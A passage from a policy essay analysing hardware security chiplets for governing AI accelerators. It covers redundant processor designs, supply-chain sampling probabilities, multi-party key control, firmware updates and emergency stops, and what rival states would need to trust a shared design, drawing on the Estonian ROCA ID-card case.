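| Arrangement | Chance that every accelerator is vulnerable | Chance that at least some are |
|---|---|---|
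| One design, 10% risk | 10% | 10% |
| Four independent designs, 10% risk each | 0.01% | 34.4% |
| Four designs with a common library, 10% risk each | 4.0% | 25.8% |
| One design after shared review, 2% risk | 2% | 2% |

The shared library raises the chance of total failure 400-fold. A common chiplet with a risk below 4% would be better than these four designs by both measures. We can only guess whether joint review could achieve that, but separate designs that share important parts provide much less protection than the same number of fully independent designs.

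### Several processors in each accelerator

Different designs protect better against evasion when they are in the same accelerator and the owner has to defeat more than one. Aarne and Petrie's two-bloc arrangement requires two security processors to agree, and Petrie and Aarne's majority vote uses three. The next table assumes that each processor independently has a 10% chance of a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of that processor.

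| Processors | Approvals needed | Chance that an owner can evade the controls | Chance that an attacker can stop the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Using two processors makes evasion much harder but sabotage easier, because either one can block an operation. Voting among three reduces both risks but requires three supply chains and extra space in the package. The circuit that counts the votes also becomes a new single point of failure, though it would be small enough to review very thoroughly.

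The table overstates the protection that three processors give if they all run the same instructions, as Petrie and Aarne propose. Comparing their results would expose a circuit that one factory had altered, but if the instructions contained a mistake, all three processors would produce the same wrong result. To protect against mistakes in the code, separate teams would have to write separate versions, and reviewers would have to check all three. That is practical for a licence check, which only returns yes or no, but it would be much harder for software that examines AI workloads.

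### From published code to finished silicon

Reviewers can't tell from published design code what a factory manufactured. Engineers use software to turn the code into a list of logic gates, arrange the gates into a layout, and make the masks for printing it. Someone could add a hidden circuit at any of these steps, and the chiplet's attestation would not reveal it.

Mistakes in production can also undermine a sound design. In a separate Estonian case, a researcher named Paršovs noticed that two ID cards had similar public keys, although each card's chip was supposed to generate its own keys. Postimees reports that the manufacturer, Gemalto, had set up machines to generate keys outside the chips, where somebody could have copied them. The authorities took nearly 18 months to verify his finding.

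Imaging a random sample of finished chips can expose hidden circuits. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one device in 1,000. If the sampling rate is p and the attacker has altered n devices, the chance of sampling at least one altered device is:

Chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If inspectors sampled one device in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one altered device if 1,000 had been altered, and a 95% chance if 3,000 had. With only ten altered devices, the chance falls to 1%. Sampling therefore works well against someone who needs thousands of unrestricted accelerators for a training run, but it offers little protection against the theft of a finished AI model, for which Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device may be enough.

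For a million accelerators, the sample would be 1,000 devices. Destroying them at $30,000 each would cost $30 million, or $30 per accelerator produced, not counting imaging. Inspectors could save most of this by sampling the chiplets before assembly, which they couldn't do with a security block on the compute die. They would still need some finished packages to check that nobody had swapped the chiplets afterwards. Aarne and Petrie expect inspectors might image only part of the sample in full detail, which would lower the chance of spotting a small change to the circuits.

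An attacker also has to get the altered chips to the right buyer. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose sending chips from each production line to randomly chosen testing sites and giving each customer a random mix of devices. They also propose hiring intelligence agencies and other teams to try to compromise production, and rewarding those that succeed.

Petrie and Aarne also mention running some of the checks on an FPGA, a chip that lets engineers configure its logic after manufacture. Its repetitive structure might be easier to inspect, and a factory would find it hard to plant a useful hidden circuit without knowing how the owner or regulator would later arrange the logic. But the configuration would need as much protection as firmware does.

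### Control of the keys

Petrie recommends protecting the authority's private key by dividing control of it among independent parties and using different keys for different batches. He would also keep encrypted backups in several places, because anyone who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable the accelerators.

If three of five signatures are required, a thief must steal three keys, and the system can survive the loss of two. Any three parties can also stop the whole fleet by refusing to sign. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder but would let any one party stop the fleet.

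Aarne and Petrie describe the opposite rule, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough. Disabling an accelerator would then require all of them to refuse a licence, which protects owners well against political abuse. But a thief would need only one state's key, and a state could keep licensing its own violators. No threshold protects equally well against both unauthorized use and wrongful shutdown, so the parties would have to decide which is more important to prevent.

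Replacing a stolen key may also be difficult. Petrie would build the authority's public key permanently into the circuit, so that nobody could change it after manufacture. If someone stole the matching private key, the accelerators would accept the thief's licences for as long as they worked. Storing the public key in rewritable memory would allow a replacement, but attackers could try to rewrite it too. Using a different permanent key for each batch would limit the damage, although the factory would have to change at least one mask each time.

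### Updates and emergency stops

Updates help contain a common-mode failure, as they did in Estonia, but they can also introduce one. Someone who controls the update process could send a hidden function to every chiplet, and an honest mistake could stop the whole fleet overnight. Operators could install each update on a small share of accelerators first and wait a few days before continuing, but if an attacker were already exploiting the flaw being fixed, the remaining accelerators would stay vulnerable during the wait.

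Petrie and Aarne want the hardware to accept an update only if enough of the named parties approve it, with different parties for different kinds of update. Security repairs could need fewer approvals than new restrictions. Someone would still have to decide which kind an update was, and a government that wanted to add a restriction might call it a security repair.

Aarne and Petrie identify a worse danger in giving states a veto over updates. A state could secretly discover a flaw that unlocks a large number of accelerators, then refuse to sign the update that fixes it. It could then ignore the rules while its rivals stayed bound by them. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility could make such a system unacceptable to important states. Letting a majority approve repairs would prevent one state from blocking them, but each state would then have to accept firmware even if it had opposed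 it.

Designers also have to choose what an accelerator does when the chiplet fails. If the accelerator stops, an attacker can cause an outage by breaking the chiplet or cutting off its licences. If it keeps running, an owner can escape the controls by breaking the chiplet. Estonia faced a similar choice with its cards. It let people keep using them for nine weeks after the researchers' warning, although an attacker could in theory have impersonated the holders. It suspended the certificates only after an update was available.

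A sensible compromise depends on what the chiplet does. If it only reports, the accelerator can keep working while an inspector investigates missing reports. If it enforces licences, a grace period of several days involves the same trade-off as a longer licence. A tamper response that permanently destroys the accelerator deserves much more caution. Operators can restart accelerators that stopped because of a licensing fault, but a mistake in shared firmware that triggered the tamper response could destroy every accelerator with the chiplet.

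### What rival states would need

A foreign laboratory's certification would probably not persuade rival states to trust a common chiplet. Many already object to foreign control of their accelerators, and they could also cite ROCA as a good technical reason for distrust. They would want to help choose the design, as Aarne and Petrie propose, and to convert the published code into a layout with their own tools. Their representatives would also have to watch production. Aarne and Petrie suggest stationing one person from each major bloc at every facility and locking the factory's machines to the approved design unless an international official authorizes a change.

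Each state should also be able to pick its own random samples and test them in its own laboratories. Otherwise, one state would depend on the other's inspectors, and a manufacturer that knew which chips they would examine could make sure those were clean.

If two blocs still could not agree on a trusted manufacturer, each could make the secure enclosure for the other's accelerators. Each would then have a strong reason to build one that the other could not open. Aarne and Petrie reject this exchange for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing function and later use it to restrict its rival's accelerators.

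The states would also need rules for disclosing flaws. Infineon knew about ROCA almost seven months before Estonia understood that its cards were affected. A similar delay between treaty partners could give one side months to unlock its own accelerators or prepare to stop the other's. Whoever maintained the chiplet would have to report each serious flaw to all the parties at the same time, without waiting for a repair. But such a rule would not make a state's intelligence agency disclose a flaw it had found itself.
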